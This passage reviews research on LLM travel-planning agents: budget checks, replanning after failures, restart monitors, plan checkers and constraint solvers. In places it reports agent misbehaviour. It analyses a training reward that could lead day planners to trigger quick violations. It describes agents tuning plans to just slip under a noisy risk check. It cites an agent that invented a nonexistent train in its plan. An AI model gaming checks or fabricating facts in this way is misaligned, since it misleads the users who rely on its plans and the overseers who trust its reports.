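Srivastava and colleagues tested RunAgent on 1,000 scheduling problems, each of which required finding a meeting time that suited everyone. GPT-4o got 58.3% right by itself. RunAgent, which also uses GPT-4o, got 75.4% without the constraint checks and 81.1% with them, so the checks account for about a quarter of the improvement. The exact gain is uncertain because the scoring accepted only one answer per problem. When the researchers reviewed the full system's 188 apparent errors by hand, they found that 51 were correct.

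RunAgent also stops enforcing its constraints once a step has failed the maximum number of times, and a model then completes the step without further checks. HiMAP-Travel similarly returns its best failed plan, so in both systems the user may receive an answer that has already failed a check.

None of RunAgent's reported tests measures whether a plan stays within a budget. Ordinary software is better for checking costs because it adds correctly every time, while a model may repeat the agent's mistake. A system could use both, with software adding up the prices and a model judging whether a room description satisfies the user's request.

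A check improves results only if the agent can respond to it. In *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model verifies each tool call, and failures go back to a planner. On ToolBench, a benchmark of requests that need online services, removing the verifier lowered the pass rate from 75.1% to 47.6%. Turning off replanning gave the same 47.6%, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from detecting an error and how much comes from a second try.

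### Uncertain prices

Fares and room rates can change between the search and the booking. A planner that can't know the final cost can still require that the plan probably stay within budget. Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*, set this probability at 90%:

Pr(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B) ≥ 0.9.

The researchers combined three existing programs into a travel assistant. One plans the itinerary, one chooses flights, hotels and other bookings, and one packs the bags. The first two share a budget because an itinerary can include paid attractions. The study used 2,728 requests for 88 trips. Most requests had a budget between 0.7 and 2 times the lowest budget for which the researchers' own system could find a plan. Prices came from a simulation in which high demand raises the prices of flights, hotels and attractions together.

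When the programs ran one after another, each followed its own rules, but the combined plan often broke a shared limit. This happened on 20.7% of the budgeted requests that had a valid plan. The rate was 67% at the lowest feasible budget and 4.5% at 1.25 times that amount. Travellers usually budget more than the minimum. The median budget in an earlier user study was about 1.5 times the minimum, and weighting the results by that study's budgets gives a failure rate of 5.2%.

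Giving each program its own safety margin doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that a flight and a hotel each cost $400 on average, with a standard deviation of $50 and a normal distribution. Each has a 90% chance of costing no more than $464, so adding the two margins gives $928. The amount that the traveller actually needs for a 90% chance of affording both depends on how the prices move together:

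| Relationship between the prices | Amount needed for 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| Independent | $891 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | $911 |
| Perfect correlation | $928 |

If the prices have a correlation of 0.5 and the budget is $920, a planner that used separate margins would reject an acceptable plan. With a budget of $900, a planner that assumed the prices were independent would accept a plan with about a 12% chance of going over budget.

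Dev and colleagues found both errors in their system. When they added a separate margin for each type of cost, no plan broke the limit, but only 30% of requests got a plan, compared with 60% when they calculated one margin for the total. When they treated the costs as independent, 92% of the plans exceeded the permitted 10% risk.

Dividing the budget in advance worked only when the shares suited the trip. For budgets close to the minimum, 1% of plans went over a limit when 5% was reserved for attractions. Reserving 30% raised that to 43%, because it left too little for everything else.

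Their own system uses a probabilistic version of the lookahead check. Before each program runs, the software simulates the total cost 2,000 times, including estimates for programs that haven't run yet. If the 90th percentile of the simulated costs exceeds the budget, the software plans the itinerary and bookings together. The estimates aren't true lower bounds, so it sometimes does this unnecessarily. In 30.5% of the cases where the software flagged a limit as too tight, separate plans would have fitted within it. A false alarm here only adds computation, whereas a ledger that rejected the purchase could rule out a valid plan.

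The system found a plan whenever an exhaustive search of the same options did. It also requested about half as many proposals from the programs as a version that always planned everything together.

### Agents that end just over the limit

Dev and colleagues also gave three language models the programs as tools and had them answer 260 requests about 20 trips under the same 90% rule. One tool estimated a plan's chance of exceeding the budget from 2,000 simulated sets of prices. In a second version, a verifier checked each finished plan, and the agent could revise it up to three times.

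| Model | Plans over the limit | With the verifier | Feasible requests with a valid plan | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18% | 15% | 69% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19% | 19% | 67% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30% | 28% | 61% | 63% |

The problem is less serious than these rates suggest. A plan counted as "over the limit" if it had more than a 10% chance of exceeding the budget, and the median risk among those plans was 10.3%, a difference few travellers would notice. The agents also broke rules about the itinerary itself in 8% to 13% of plans, which is likely to matter more to travellers.

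The agents ended up so close to the limit because they adjusted their plans until the estimated risk was just under 10%. An estimate from 2,000 simulations is slightly too high for some plans and too low for others. An agent that looks for a plan just under the limit tends to pick one whose estimate is too low. The verifier couldn't detect this because it used the same 2,000 sets of prices.

Ordinary software has the same problem when it selects plans this way. In an early version of Dev and colleagues' system, every plan passed the system's own check, but 22% failed when the researchers simulated the prices again. They fixed this by testing each plan on 2,000 new sets of prices. A plan passes only if it exceeds the budget in at most 8.85% of them, a limit that allows for sampling error. If it fails, the software looks for a cheaper one. After this change, no plan failed the researchers'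 independent check, and as many requests received a plan as before.

The same test hurt the language models' results much more. It rejected 54% to 67% of their budgeted plans and reduced the share of feasible requests with a valid plan from 61–69% to 32–41%. Many of the rejected plans probably satisfied the 10% rule, since a plan with a true risk of 9.5% would pass only about one time in six. Dev and colleagues applied the test after the agents had finished, so the agents couldn't switch to cheaper options. The losses would probably be smaller if the agents could revise their plans or aimed for a lower risk from the start. For the researchers' own system, raising the cost estimate by 2% worked as well as the new simulations, without reducing the number of requests that received a plan.

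Running new simulations doesn't help if the simulator is wrong. When Dev and colleagues made prices vary 25% more than the system assumed, only 0.7% of its plans still met the 90% rule. A plan can miss this rule and still usually stay within budget. For example, if costs are normally distributed, a 9% risk of going over budget would rise to about 14%. But the simulated prices have never been compared with what travellers paid for these trips, so the real risk could be higher or lower.

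## Stopping early and replanning

After a ledger rejects the $260 flight home, the system can complete the $1,000 trip only by changing the hotel and trying again. Detecting the problem earlier leaves more time and tool calls for further attempts.

### How HiMAP-Travel replans

In Bui and colleagues' system, replanning starts when a day planner reports that it can't complete its day. The software cancels the other planners' work and rolls back the ledger. The coordinator then reads the report, which gives the estimated shortfall and the type of problem (budget, time or availability), and assigns the days again. The system allows three rounds of planning in total.

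The work saved by a failure report depends on which day fails. The planners for a seven-day trip run in batches of three, so a report from day one can save the planning of days four to seven, while a report from day seven comes after the other six days are finished. Cancelling a planner can also leave a problem undiscovered, and that problem may make the next round fail.

In one recorded run, the task was to plan a three-day trip to Maryland for eight people on a $6,500 budget, with accommodation that allowed children under 10. The coordinator first chose Baltimore. The planner for day two made ten errors, and the resulting report listed availability as the problem, with a shortfall of $0. The coordinator looked up the cities in Maryland again, found Baltimore, Hagerstown and Salisbury, and chose Salisbury. The new plan met all the constraints and stayed within the budget.

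Replanning saved this trip, but the run doesn't show overspending being detected early. The report came only after ten errors and left out the rule about children, which may have caused the trouble. The coordinator had to guess that another city would be better. The report also included an instruction not to move money between days, because all the planners share one total. So in the $1,000 trip, a day-one planner with a hint of $333 could spend the $460 it needs, as long as the other days left enough.

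Bui and colleagues counted 71 changes that the coordinator made after such reports. It changed the city 47 times, which solved the problem in 37 cases. Reordering the route worked in 6 of 13 cases. Visiting fewer cities worked in all 5 cases, though this could violate a request for a set number of cities.

The system accepted a plan in the first round for 111 of the 180 validation requests, in the second for 51 and in the third for 14. It never accepted a plan for the other four. These counts give a first-round success rate of 62%, but the paper reports 89% elsewhere. Acceptance only means that no day planner reported a problem. The final pass rate of 52.78% corresponds to 95 valid plans, so at least 81 of the 176 accepted plans failed TravelPlanner's checks without triggering another round.

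### A reward for early reports

During training, a day planner in HiMAP-Travel receives the reward

0.7 × G + 0.3 × D + 0.15 × E,

where G scores the whole trip and D scores the planner's own day. E is 1 if the planner detects a violation in fewer than five tool calls, and 0 otherwise. Three things count as a violation: an exceeded budget, more than three errors, or a failure to carry out the plan.

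This could reward planners for running into violations. A planner gets the bonus if its first four tool calls all produce errors, even if the day was feasible, but not if it completes the day without trouble. However, a valid trip adds at least 0.7 to the reward, much more than the bonus, so a planner has little reason to spoil a trip that will probably succeed.

The incentive is stronger on requests that usually fail. The training method compares four attempts at the same request and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all four fail equally badly, the one that reports a violation early scores highest, and the model learns to produce more attempts like it. This is useful if the day was impossible, because the planner should give up quickly, but if the day was feasible, the report is a false stop, ending a run that could have succeeded.

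Bui and colleagues don't report how often false stops occurred. They subtract 0.1 from the coordinator's reward for each round, which discourages needless replanning, but this penalty doesn't apply to the day planners that send the reports. A safer bonus would reward a report only if an exhaustive search of the day's options confirmed it. Bui and colleagues' conference slides list only the first two terms of the day planner's reward, so the final system may not have used the bonus, or the slides may omit it.

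### The test without the early-report reward

Bui and colleagues also tested the system without this reward.

| | With the reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Final pass rate | 52.78% | 50.1% |
| Final pass rate on hard requests | 36.8% | 31.2% |
| Over budget | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| Share of reports within five tool calls | 73.2% | 40.8% |
| Average time per plan | 72 s | 108 s |

The reward led to earlier reports and faster planning, but its effect on success is uncertain. Across 180 requests, the difference in final pass rate amounts to about five plans, and the number of over-budget plans differs by about three. If only five requests changed outcome and all five favoured the reward, a result this one-sided would occur about 6% of the time even if the reward had no effect. Some requests probably went each way, which weakens the evidence. With 15 in favour and 10 against, that probability would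 be 42%.

The 50.1% may be an average over several runs, because no whole number of plans out of 180 gives that percentage. This would make the difference more credible, since the full system's pass rate had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points across four runs. But Bui and colleagues don't give the spread for the version without the reward, and repeated runs on the same 180 requests are weak evidence of how the system would do on others.

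The reward shortened the average replanning round from 38.1 to 24.3 seconds, which explains only part of the 36 seconds saved per request in the table. Most requests don't need a second round, so shorter rounds would save well under 14 seconds per request. The version without the reward may have needed more rounds. The higher share of early reports could mean either that planners found real problems sooner or that they caused more quick violations.

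### The test without replanning

In a separate test, Bui and colleagues removed replanning, so the system had only one round. The final pass rate fell from 52.78% to 48.9%, and the share of plans over budget rose from 4.1% to 15.2%. On the 60 hard requests, the pass rate fell from 36.8% to 22.4%, or about nine fewer passing plans.

Replanning may raise the overall pass rate by more than the reported 3.9 points. Without it, the pass rate fell by 4.8 points on easy requests, 6.3 on medium requests and 14.4 on hard ones. The three groups are the same size, so the average loss is 8.5 points, more than twice the reported figure.

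Bui and colleagues credit the gain on hard requests to fail-fast detection, but their test doesn't isolate its effect. The version without replanning had one attempt instead of three, so the comparison measures the value of extra attempts. Those attempts could have helped even if the system had discovered each failure only after planning the whole trip. A test of early detection would keep the three attempts but delay the failure reports, for example until every day was planned.

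The test without the early-report reward comes closer to isolating the effect of early detection, because both versions could replan. Removing the reward lowered results on hard requests by 5.6 points, or about three plans. Comparing the system with ATLAS, which checks finished plans, doesn't isolate the effect either, because their published results come from different language models.

### When early detection produces more valid plans

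Suppose that an agent has 90 tool calls, a full attempt takes 30, and each attempt has a 40% chance of success. If the agent discovers failures only at the end of an attempt, it can make three attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%.

If the agent detects every failure after five calls, it can fail 12 times and still have 30 calls left for a complete attempt. With 13 attempts, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.6¹³, or over 99%.

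The result changes if the system allows at most three attempts.

| Failure detected after | Attempts possible in 90 calls | Chance of success | Chance with at most three attempts | Average calls with at most three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 calls | 3 | 78% | 78% | 59 |
| 20 calls | 4 | 87% | 78% | 47 |
| 10 calls | 7 | 97% | 78% | 35 |
| 5 calls | 13 | over 99% | 78% | 29 |

With the cap, detecting failures after five calls halves the average number of calls but adds no successes. HiMAP-Travel has a cap of three rounds, which may be why the early-report reward cut planning time by a third but had little measured effect on success.

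Raising the cap would probably not help HiMAP-Travel much, though. Bui and colleagues found that further rounds added less than half a point. Most failed plans never led to another round because no planner reported a problem. Catching those failures would require checks that cover more of the constraints.

Agents in other settings do leave usable time unspent. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) used recorded runs on two benchmarks, AutoLab and FrontierSWE, to calculate the effect of starting a new attempt whenever an agent quit with time left. The restarts improved results by using this leftover time, an extra 20% to 26% of a task's time budget. Compared with the best fixed division of the same total time into attempts, this rule did about as well on AutoLab and 9.6 points better on FrontierSWE.

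The calculation with 90 calls assumes perfect detection. If the detector also stops a quarter of the attempts that would have succeeded, each attempt has only a 30% chance of success. Thirteen attempts still give a 99% chance of at least one success, but three attempts give 66%, which is worse than the 78% without early stopping.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and failed every time on 28, and restarting will rarely help on tasks like the latter. In the extreme case, an agent with a 40% success rate would always solve 40% of its tasks and never solve the rest, so 13 attempts would be no better than one. Replanning can help by changing something between attempts, as HiMAP-Travel did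 when it replaced Baltimore with Salisbury.

### When restarting is better than continuing

Stopping a run gives up whatever chance of success it had left. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show that a failure monitor's accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether restarting helps. Let s be the share of runs that would succeed if left alone. The monitor stops a share t of the failing runs and a share f of the successful ones, and each replacement has a chance q of success within the remaining budget. Restarting changes the success rate by

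(1 − s) × t × q − s × f × (1 − q).

The first term counts the runs that succeed only because they were restarted, and the second counts the runs that fail only because they were restarted. For example, if half of all runs would succeed without a restart, a monitor that stops 90% of the failing runs and 10% of the successful ones is 90% accurate. Restarting the runs it stops lowers the success rate by 5 points if the replacements never succeed, but raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80% of the time.

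Jain and Vedam also ran a coding agent on 19 issues from one software project, with up to 30 calls per run. Restarting unfinished runs after 16 calls appeared to raise one model's success rate by 2.29 points, but this gain came from a single failed attempt on one task and did not recur on new tasks. For a second model, restarting lowered the rate by 42.29 points. On every task where that model still had an unfinished run after 16 calls, continuing did better than restarting.

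The right time to restart is also hard to see in the record of a run. To estimate an agent's chance of success at intermediate points in failed runs, Shen and colleagues restored the agent to each point and let it continue many times, using about 331 continuations per run. Expected success rose from 44% to 57% when the agent restarted as soon as a new attempt had a clearly better chance than continuing.

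Restarting at the step that a language model had marked as the first mistake lowered expected success by 3 to 8 points. Shen and colleagues tested 95 of these steps and found that the agent's chance of success had not dropped at 64 of them.

A lookahead check can find budget dead ends without hundreds of trial runs, which makes them easier to locate than failures the check can't detect, such as repeated search errors.

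*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) found that continuing can be much better than restarting, although it tested a model solving reasoning problems without tools. In all nine comparisons with equal total computation, continuing the model's own reasoning beat restarting by a median of 31 percentage points. The comparisons used only cases in which the model first reached a set chance of success at the last point measured, and this selection favoured continuing.

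### Undoing a single step

A system can also intervene without restarting the run. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict failure during a run. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per run.

The predictor scored 0.94 at ranking failing runs above successful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the interventions often caused harm. On a question-answering benchmark, they lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to 38.5% or less. The same interventions left GLM-4.7's rate unchanged or lowered it by up to about four points.

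The interventions helped a little on household tasks that the agents usually failed, where the best version raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. In a pilot on these tasks, the interventions rescued about 12% of the failing runs but disrupted about 56% of the successful ones. They still helped overall because 89% of the runs would have failed anyway:

0.89 × 12 − 0.11 × 56 ≈ 4.5 points.

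If only half the runs had been failing, the same rates would have lowered success by 22 points. HiMAP-Travel fails on nearly half of TravelPlanner's requests, so an intervention with these rates would lower its success rate a lot. But the rates depend heavily on the agent, so Vasudev and colleagues suggest measuring them on about 50 tasks before using an intervention.

### What a new attempt keeps

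*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a new attempt should reuse work from the old one. A small monitor tracked coding agents and stopped runs that it predicted would fail. The new attempt either started from scratch or had access to the stopped run's code edits, which it could use or ignore, but not to the earlier conversation. The table shows success rates on 100 tasks, averaged over five runs, with the monitor set to stop at most 25% of the runs that would have succeeded.

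| Model | No monitor | Restart from scratch | Restart with earlier edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 49.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 63.6% | 65.2% |

The published rates imply that the monitor stopped about 194 of Qwen3.6-27B's 500 runs, including about 80 that would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch rescued about 23 failing runs and lost 22 successful ones. Offering the agent its earlier edits rescued about 33 and lost 7. Much of the benefit of offering the edits therefore came from losing fewer successful runs.

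Wang and colleagues let the agent finish its current edits after the alarm, so that the new attempt wouldn't inherit half-finished code. This worked better than stopping immediately. With Qwen3.6-27B, it reduced the share of falsely stopped runs that ended in failure from 18.8% to 8.8%.

The higher success rates required more computation. Each new attempt had a fresh budget, and restarting with the earlier edits used 37% to 44% more tokens than running the agents normally. Restarting from scratch used 10% to 18% more. The comparison doesn't show whether using the same extra tokens in another way would have worked as well.

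HiMAP-Travel's rollback is closer to restarting from scratch, because each day planner starts again with the ledger restored. This can discard good choices, such as the flights and meals in the $1,000 trip, where only the hotel needs to change. A system that kept the other purchases would have less to redo and fewer chances to make new mistakes, but Bui and colleagues did not test this.

### Stopping without another attempt

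Some systems stop runs only to save computation. The rule that Lin and colleagues tested in BAGEN, for example, saved tokens but slightly lowered the success rate. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, calculate when such stopping lowers the cost per solved task. Let g be the share of the agents' running costs that stopping saves, m the cost of monitoring as a share of those running costs, and r the share of successful runs that the monitor stops. Stopping pays off only if

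g > m + r.

One monitor for stopping runs early is a group of small language models that read the agent's last three steps. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, it let 99% of successful runs finish and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. On the more expensive SWE-bench Pro, it lowered this cost by 24% but stopped about 40 of the 144 runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

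Better predictions did not always save money. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate monitor in the study, but its checks of Claude Sonnet 4.6's SWE-bench Verified runs cost 45% as much as the runs and saved only 16%.

Of these experiments, the closest to planning within a budget is the one Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran in *Doomed from the Start*. They studied small models on WebShop, where an agent searches an online shop and buys an item that matches a request. They predicted failure from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. The activations were useful from the first round of interaction, while the agent's visible behaviour became informative only in the third or fourth.

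Stopping early saved 25% to 55% of the tokens on WebShop, depending on the model, at a setting meant to preserve 90% of successful runs. Ruan and colleagues suggest using the saved tokens for retries but did not test this. Their monitor predicts only whether the whole task will fail, so it can't identify which purchase the agent should change.

Restarts can also shorten runs when used during training. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trained a search agent with a rule that restarted any attempt longer than 32,768 tokens, up to three times. The trained agent produced fewer extremely long answers, even with the rule turned off. Its accuracy changed by −2.3, 0.0 and +1.9 points in three comparisons, so the shorter runs did not consistently improve it.

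## Checking finished plans and using constraint solvers

An agent can also plan the whole trip, find that it costs $1,120 against a budget of $1,000, and then revise the plan. The agent hasn't booked anything yet, so finding the problem late wastes only computation. Some systems test each complete plan and send the errors back to the model. Others use a constraint solver to choose the flights and hotels, and the solver either finds a plan within the budget or proves that none exists.

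### Generate, test and repeat

In the simplest version, a model writes a complete plan, a checker tests it against every constraint, and the software adds any errors to the prompt for the next attempt. This repeats until a plan passes or the attempts run out. For the $1,120 trip, the checker would report that the plan is $120 over budget, and the model could switch to the cheaper hotel.

LLM-Modulo, an early framework of this type, pairs a language model that proposes plans with outside verifiers that decide whether the plans are valid. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues applied it to travel planning in a 2024 case study, which PromptLayer's *Can AI Plan Your Dream Vacation?* (2024) summarises. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2025) note in *ATLAS* that most work of this kind gives the model all the travel information at the start. That work therefore doesn't test whether a failed check can lead to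 a better search.

### How ATLAS works

ATLAS, which Choi and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, combines checks on finished plans with new searches. It has five parts, all of which use a language model:

- The Search Agent looks up flights, hotels and other options.
- The Constraint Manager lists the rules that the plan must follow. Some come from the request, some from the search results (such as a hotel's minimum stay) and some from common sense (such as returning to the starting city).
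- The Planner writes a complete plan. It also receives its earlier failed plans and the reasons they failed.
- The Checker calls the plan valid, invalid or unsatisfiable. The last verdict means that no plan can meet the constraints with the options found so far.
- The Search Advisor suggests what to look up next.

The Planner revises the plan after an "invalid" verdict. The Search Advisor requests another search after an "unsatisfiable" verdict or three failed checks. With up to ten extra searches, ATLAS can make 33 checks per request, but it resolves most requests within 15 checks.

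With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ATLAS's final pass rate on TravelPlanner was 44.4% on the validation requests and 35.0% on the test requests, compared with 20.6% and 19.5% for an ordinary agent loop using the same model. With Claude Sonnet 4, ATLAS passed 18.0% of the test requests and the ordinary loop passed 10.4%. ATLAS performed worse on longer trips. With Gemini, it passed 75% of three-day validation requests but only 27% of seven-day ones.

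Choi and colleagues also varied the number of checks and searches, using Gemini on the validation requests.

| Version | Final pass rate |
|---|---|
| One search, no checks | 17.8% |
| One search, one check | 29.4% |
| One search, up to three checks | 31.1% |
| One search, up to five checks | 32.2% |
| Up to three checks per search, one extra search | 40.6% |
| Up to three checks per search, five extra searches | 44.4% |

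The first check added almost 12 points, but the next four together added fewer than three. One extra search then added more than nine. Many of the remaining failures must therefore have come from missing information. An agent that has found only the $220 hotel can't make the trip affordable by checking its plan again.

The pass rate also depended on the list of constraints. Without the Constraint Manager, it fell from 44.4% to 30.0%. Giving the Constraint Manager two of TravelPlanner's rules, which forbid repeated restaurants and conflicting means of transport, raised it to 59.4%.

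### What a finished plan makes possible

A check on a finished plan does not have to estimate the minimum remaining cost, because every item already has a price. It therefore avoids the errors that a poor estimate causes in a lookahead check. It can also apply discounts that depend on the whole basket.

Omissions are also easier to detect once the plan is finished. If the agent forgets to book a hotel night, checking each purchase won't reveal the omission, and the total will look better because it leaves out the cost of that night.

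The repair can then change any part of the plan, whereas a day planner in HiMAP-Travel can change only its own day.

*PIVOT* (2026) describes a large repair to a plan for a two-day trip from Hangzhou to Shaoxing. The agent had found only a 16:30 train, so it invented one at 6:40. The plan also listed the fare as 16 yuan instead of 520, scheduled a scenic area after closing time and left out a museum. The system traced the problem to the incomplete train search, made eight new tool calls and rearranged both days, which raised the plan's score from 0.188 to 0.875. Checking the train against the search results could have exposed the invented train earlier, but not the missing museum.

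### What late checking costs

Checking a finished plan can take few resources. HiMAP-Travel also validates its finished itineraries, which takes 3.9 of the 72 seconds it needs for a seven-day trip. Writing another plan takes much longer than checking one. In ATLAS, the Planner uses the most resources, while the Checker and the Constraint Manager add little.

*LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) presents a system that tests finished plans with fixed rules and then edits selected parts. The editing adds 30 to 300 seconds per plan. Removing either the tests or the editing nearly halves the final pass rate.

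Bui and colleagues argue that the delay from late checking grows with the square of the trip plan's length. They name ATLAS as an example but did not time it. Choi and colleagues timed ATLAS using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Trip length | Ordinary loop, median | ATLAS, median | ATLAS, slowest quarter of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.4 min | 4.1 min | Over 6.5 min |
| 5 days | 2.8 min | 8.3 min | Over 26.2 min |
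| 7 days | 3.8 min | 8.0 min | Over 19.9 min |

ATLAS took two to three times as long as the ordinary loop, and its median output had 9 to 14 times as many tokens. But its median time only doubled from three-day to seven-day trips, which are 2.3 times as long. If the time had grown with the square of trip length, it would have increased 5.4-fold.

The slowest runs give Bui and colleagues more support. The time exceeded by the slowest quarter of runs quadrupled between three-day and five-day trips, although it fell again for seven-day trips. The text of *ATLAS* gives higher median times than its table, about 6 minutes for three-day trips and 15 for longer ones, but even these grew only 2.5-fold. A cap of 120 tool calls per request may have limited the time spent on long trips.

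HiMAP-Travel took 72 seconds, far less than the eight minutes ATLAS took for a seven-day trip. But HiMAP-Travel used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and planned several days at once, so the difference doesn't measure how much time late checks add.

### Models that check their own plans

Asking a model to reflect on its own plan has much less effect than giving it an accurate list of errors. When Choi and colleagues added Reflexion to the ordinary loop, the pass rate on the test requests rose from 19.5% to 22.7% with Gemini and fell from 10.4% to 9.1% with Claude Sonnet 4. Xiao and colleagues found that Reflexion doubled the share of correct travel plans on DeepPlanning, where a checker scored each finished attempt. The models and benchmarks differ, but the better feedback from the checker probably explains part of the contrast.

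In May 2026, Zhang, Ye and colleagues tested five planning skills separately: extracting constraints, using tools, generating a plan, identifying errors and correcting them. They supplied correct inputs for each skill so that earlier mistakes wouldn't affect the result. According to gentic.news' *LLMs Fail at Implicit Travel Constraints, New Benchmark Shows*, self-correction was ineffective because models were too sensitive to minor errors and persisted with wrong choices. In the $1,000 trip, a model might replace a good flight because of a minor error, or keep the expensive hotel.

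A model can also find an error but fail to fix it. In one *TravelEval* case, an agent using Reflexion correctly identified a problem with the schedule, but its revised plan still ended both days between 1:00 and 1:30 a.m.

ATLAS's Checker is a language model, so the system's results show that models can check plans to some extent. The Checker has a separate role and a written list of constraints, which may make its task easier. It still makes mistakes. In one run, the Planner proposed driving from Pittsburgh to Baltimore and back, which the Constraint Manager had already priced at $40. The Checker called the request unsatisfiable because the search results listed only the outbound drive. ATLAS then searched for flights and used them instead, although the drive would probably have been fine.

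Feedback from an outside evaluator was more useful. In a test with live web search, Choi and colleagues told each system which constraints its finished plan had broken and let it revise. ATLAS's pass rate rose from 26.1% to 69.4% after one round of feedback and to 83.9% after two. The ordinary loop's pass rate rose from 21.1% to 58.9%. Choi and colleagues' headline result of 84% for ATLAS therefore depends on two rounds of outside correction. The test also excluded constraints on room types and house rules, because live search results rarely include that information.

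### Planning with a constraint solver

A solver removes the need for repeated attempts by handling all the choices together. A language model turns the request into constraints, and the agent looks up the available options. Software then expresses both as formulas, and the solver searches for values that satisfy every formula.

In the three-day trip, let h₁ and h₂ be the hotel prices for the two nights, each either $120 or $220. The flights cost $560 and the meals $120, so the budget constraint is

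560 + 120 + h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1,000,

which means that h₁ + h₂ can be at most $320. The possible sums are $240, $340 and $440, so the solver chooses the cheaper hotel for both nights. The agent can't reach a dead end by booking the expensive hotel first, because it books nothing until the solver has found a complete plan.

*Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) names two common ways to state constraint problems. Boolean satisfiability uses variables that are true or false. Satisfiability modulo theories also allows arithmetic, which makes it convenient for budgets.

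Hao and colleagues used the arithmetic version in 2024, in the system that delivered plans for 179 of TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests. Choi and colleagues report that this system had a 93.9% success rate with GPT-4, about twice ATLAS's best rate without the extra rules. They object that it relied on advance knowledge of the benchmark's constraints and evaluation. This advantage could be large, since ATLAS gained 15 points from learning just two rules. It makes a direct comparison with ATLAS unfair, but the solver's result is just as useful to a travel company, which could write down its own rules in advance.

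The 93.9% also depends on how TravelPlanner represents travel. *CRAFT* (2026), which presents a route-planning system, points out that such benchmarks look up travel times in a table. A system can therefore get a perfect score without working out a route.

### How a solver identifies conflicting constraints

A solver can prove that no valid plan exists among the options it has. Many solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that can't all be true together. The core is more useful to the traveller than a bare refusal.

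Suppose the traveller wants a three-day trip for at most $1,000, with vegetarian restaurants and a hotel with a pool. Only the $220 hotel has a pool, so the cheapest trip that meets the other requirements costs $1,120. The budget, the pool and the length of the trip form a core, and giving up any one of them resolves the conflict.

| Change to the request | Cost of the cheapest trip |
|---|---|
| Drop the $1,000 limit | $1,120 |
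| Accept a hotel without a pool | $920 |
| Shorten the trip to two days | $860 |

Dropping the vegetarian requirement wouldn't help, so it isn't part of this core. Solvers don't always return the smallest possible core, so software may need to test whether it can remove more constraints from the core.

The core doesn't show which constraint the traveller would rather give up. *Trip+* instructs agents to ask the user, unless the user has already allowed them to answer that there is no solution. They may give that answer only when tool results or known constraints prove the conflict, such as when an explicit budget is below the minimum verifiable cost. A budget range in the user's profile doesn't count as a hard limit.

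The proof also covers only the options the agent has found, so the agent should search again before refusing, as ATLAS does after an "unsatisfiable" verdict. Choi and colleagues suggest adding a formal solver to ATLAS's Checker, which would make those verdicts more reliable.

### Translation errors

The solver's guarantee applies to the formulas, so a mistake in translating the request can still produce a bad plan. If the model enters a nightly rate as the price of both nights, the solver can return the $1,120 trip as affordable. If the model turns "a pool if possible" into a requirement, the solver will reject every plan within the $1,000 budget, including the $920 trip. If the model omits a constraint, the solver may return a plan that breaks it.

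Zhang, Ye and colleagues found that models extract the stated constraints in TravelPlanner almost perfectly. Unstated requirements are harder. For example, gentic.news says a model might miss the norm of a reasonable layover time.

The translation method also determines which constraints the solver can handle. *CRAFT* describes systems in which the model fills in a structured form for existing software. Users can write requests in ordinary language, but the software supports only a fixed set of constraints. In other systems, the model writes the constraints as code, which allows new kinds of constraint but can introduce new programming errors. CRAFT combines the two approaches and uses a fixed program to run the code.

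### Learning constraints from feedback

Users often reveal a constraint only when they object to a finished plan, and an agent that misinterprets the objection can rule out good options. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that treats each inferred constraint as a guess. TRACE proposes several options that satisfy both the guess and the constraints it has already accepted. It rejects the guess if the feedback on any of these options contradicts it, and otherwise accepts it as a constraint.

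For example, TRACE might guess that a user wants a film from the 1980s. The reply "I wanted something from the 90s" contradicts this guess and suggests a new one. "I wanted a comedy" suggests another constraint but doesn't contradict the guess about the decade.

If each reply has a probability q of exposing a wrong guess, and the replies are independent, the guess survives m tests with probability

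(1 − q)ᵐ.

If each test independently exposes a wrong guess with probability q = 0.3, a wrong guess survives five tests about 17% of the time and 15 tests about 0.5% of the time. More tests make errors rarer but require the user to judge more options.

On a film-recommendation task, TRACE succeeded in 90% of runs, while the best method that immediately accepted each inferred constraint succeeded in 23%. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the inferred constraints with wrong ones, TRACE still succeeded in 60% of runs and the other method in 8%. When every method could show the user at most 20 recommendation lists, TRACE succeeded 73% of the time, compared with at most 42% for agents that simply received the feedback in their prompts.

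These results depend on detecting contradictions reliably. In one variant, a language model replaced the rule-based software that detects contradictions, and the share of runs that found an acceptable list at any point fell from 57% to 21%.

Li and colleagues also tested TRACE on 50 TravelPlanner requests. They supplied the travel information in advance and used the evaluator's error messages as feedback.

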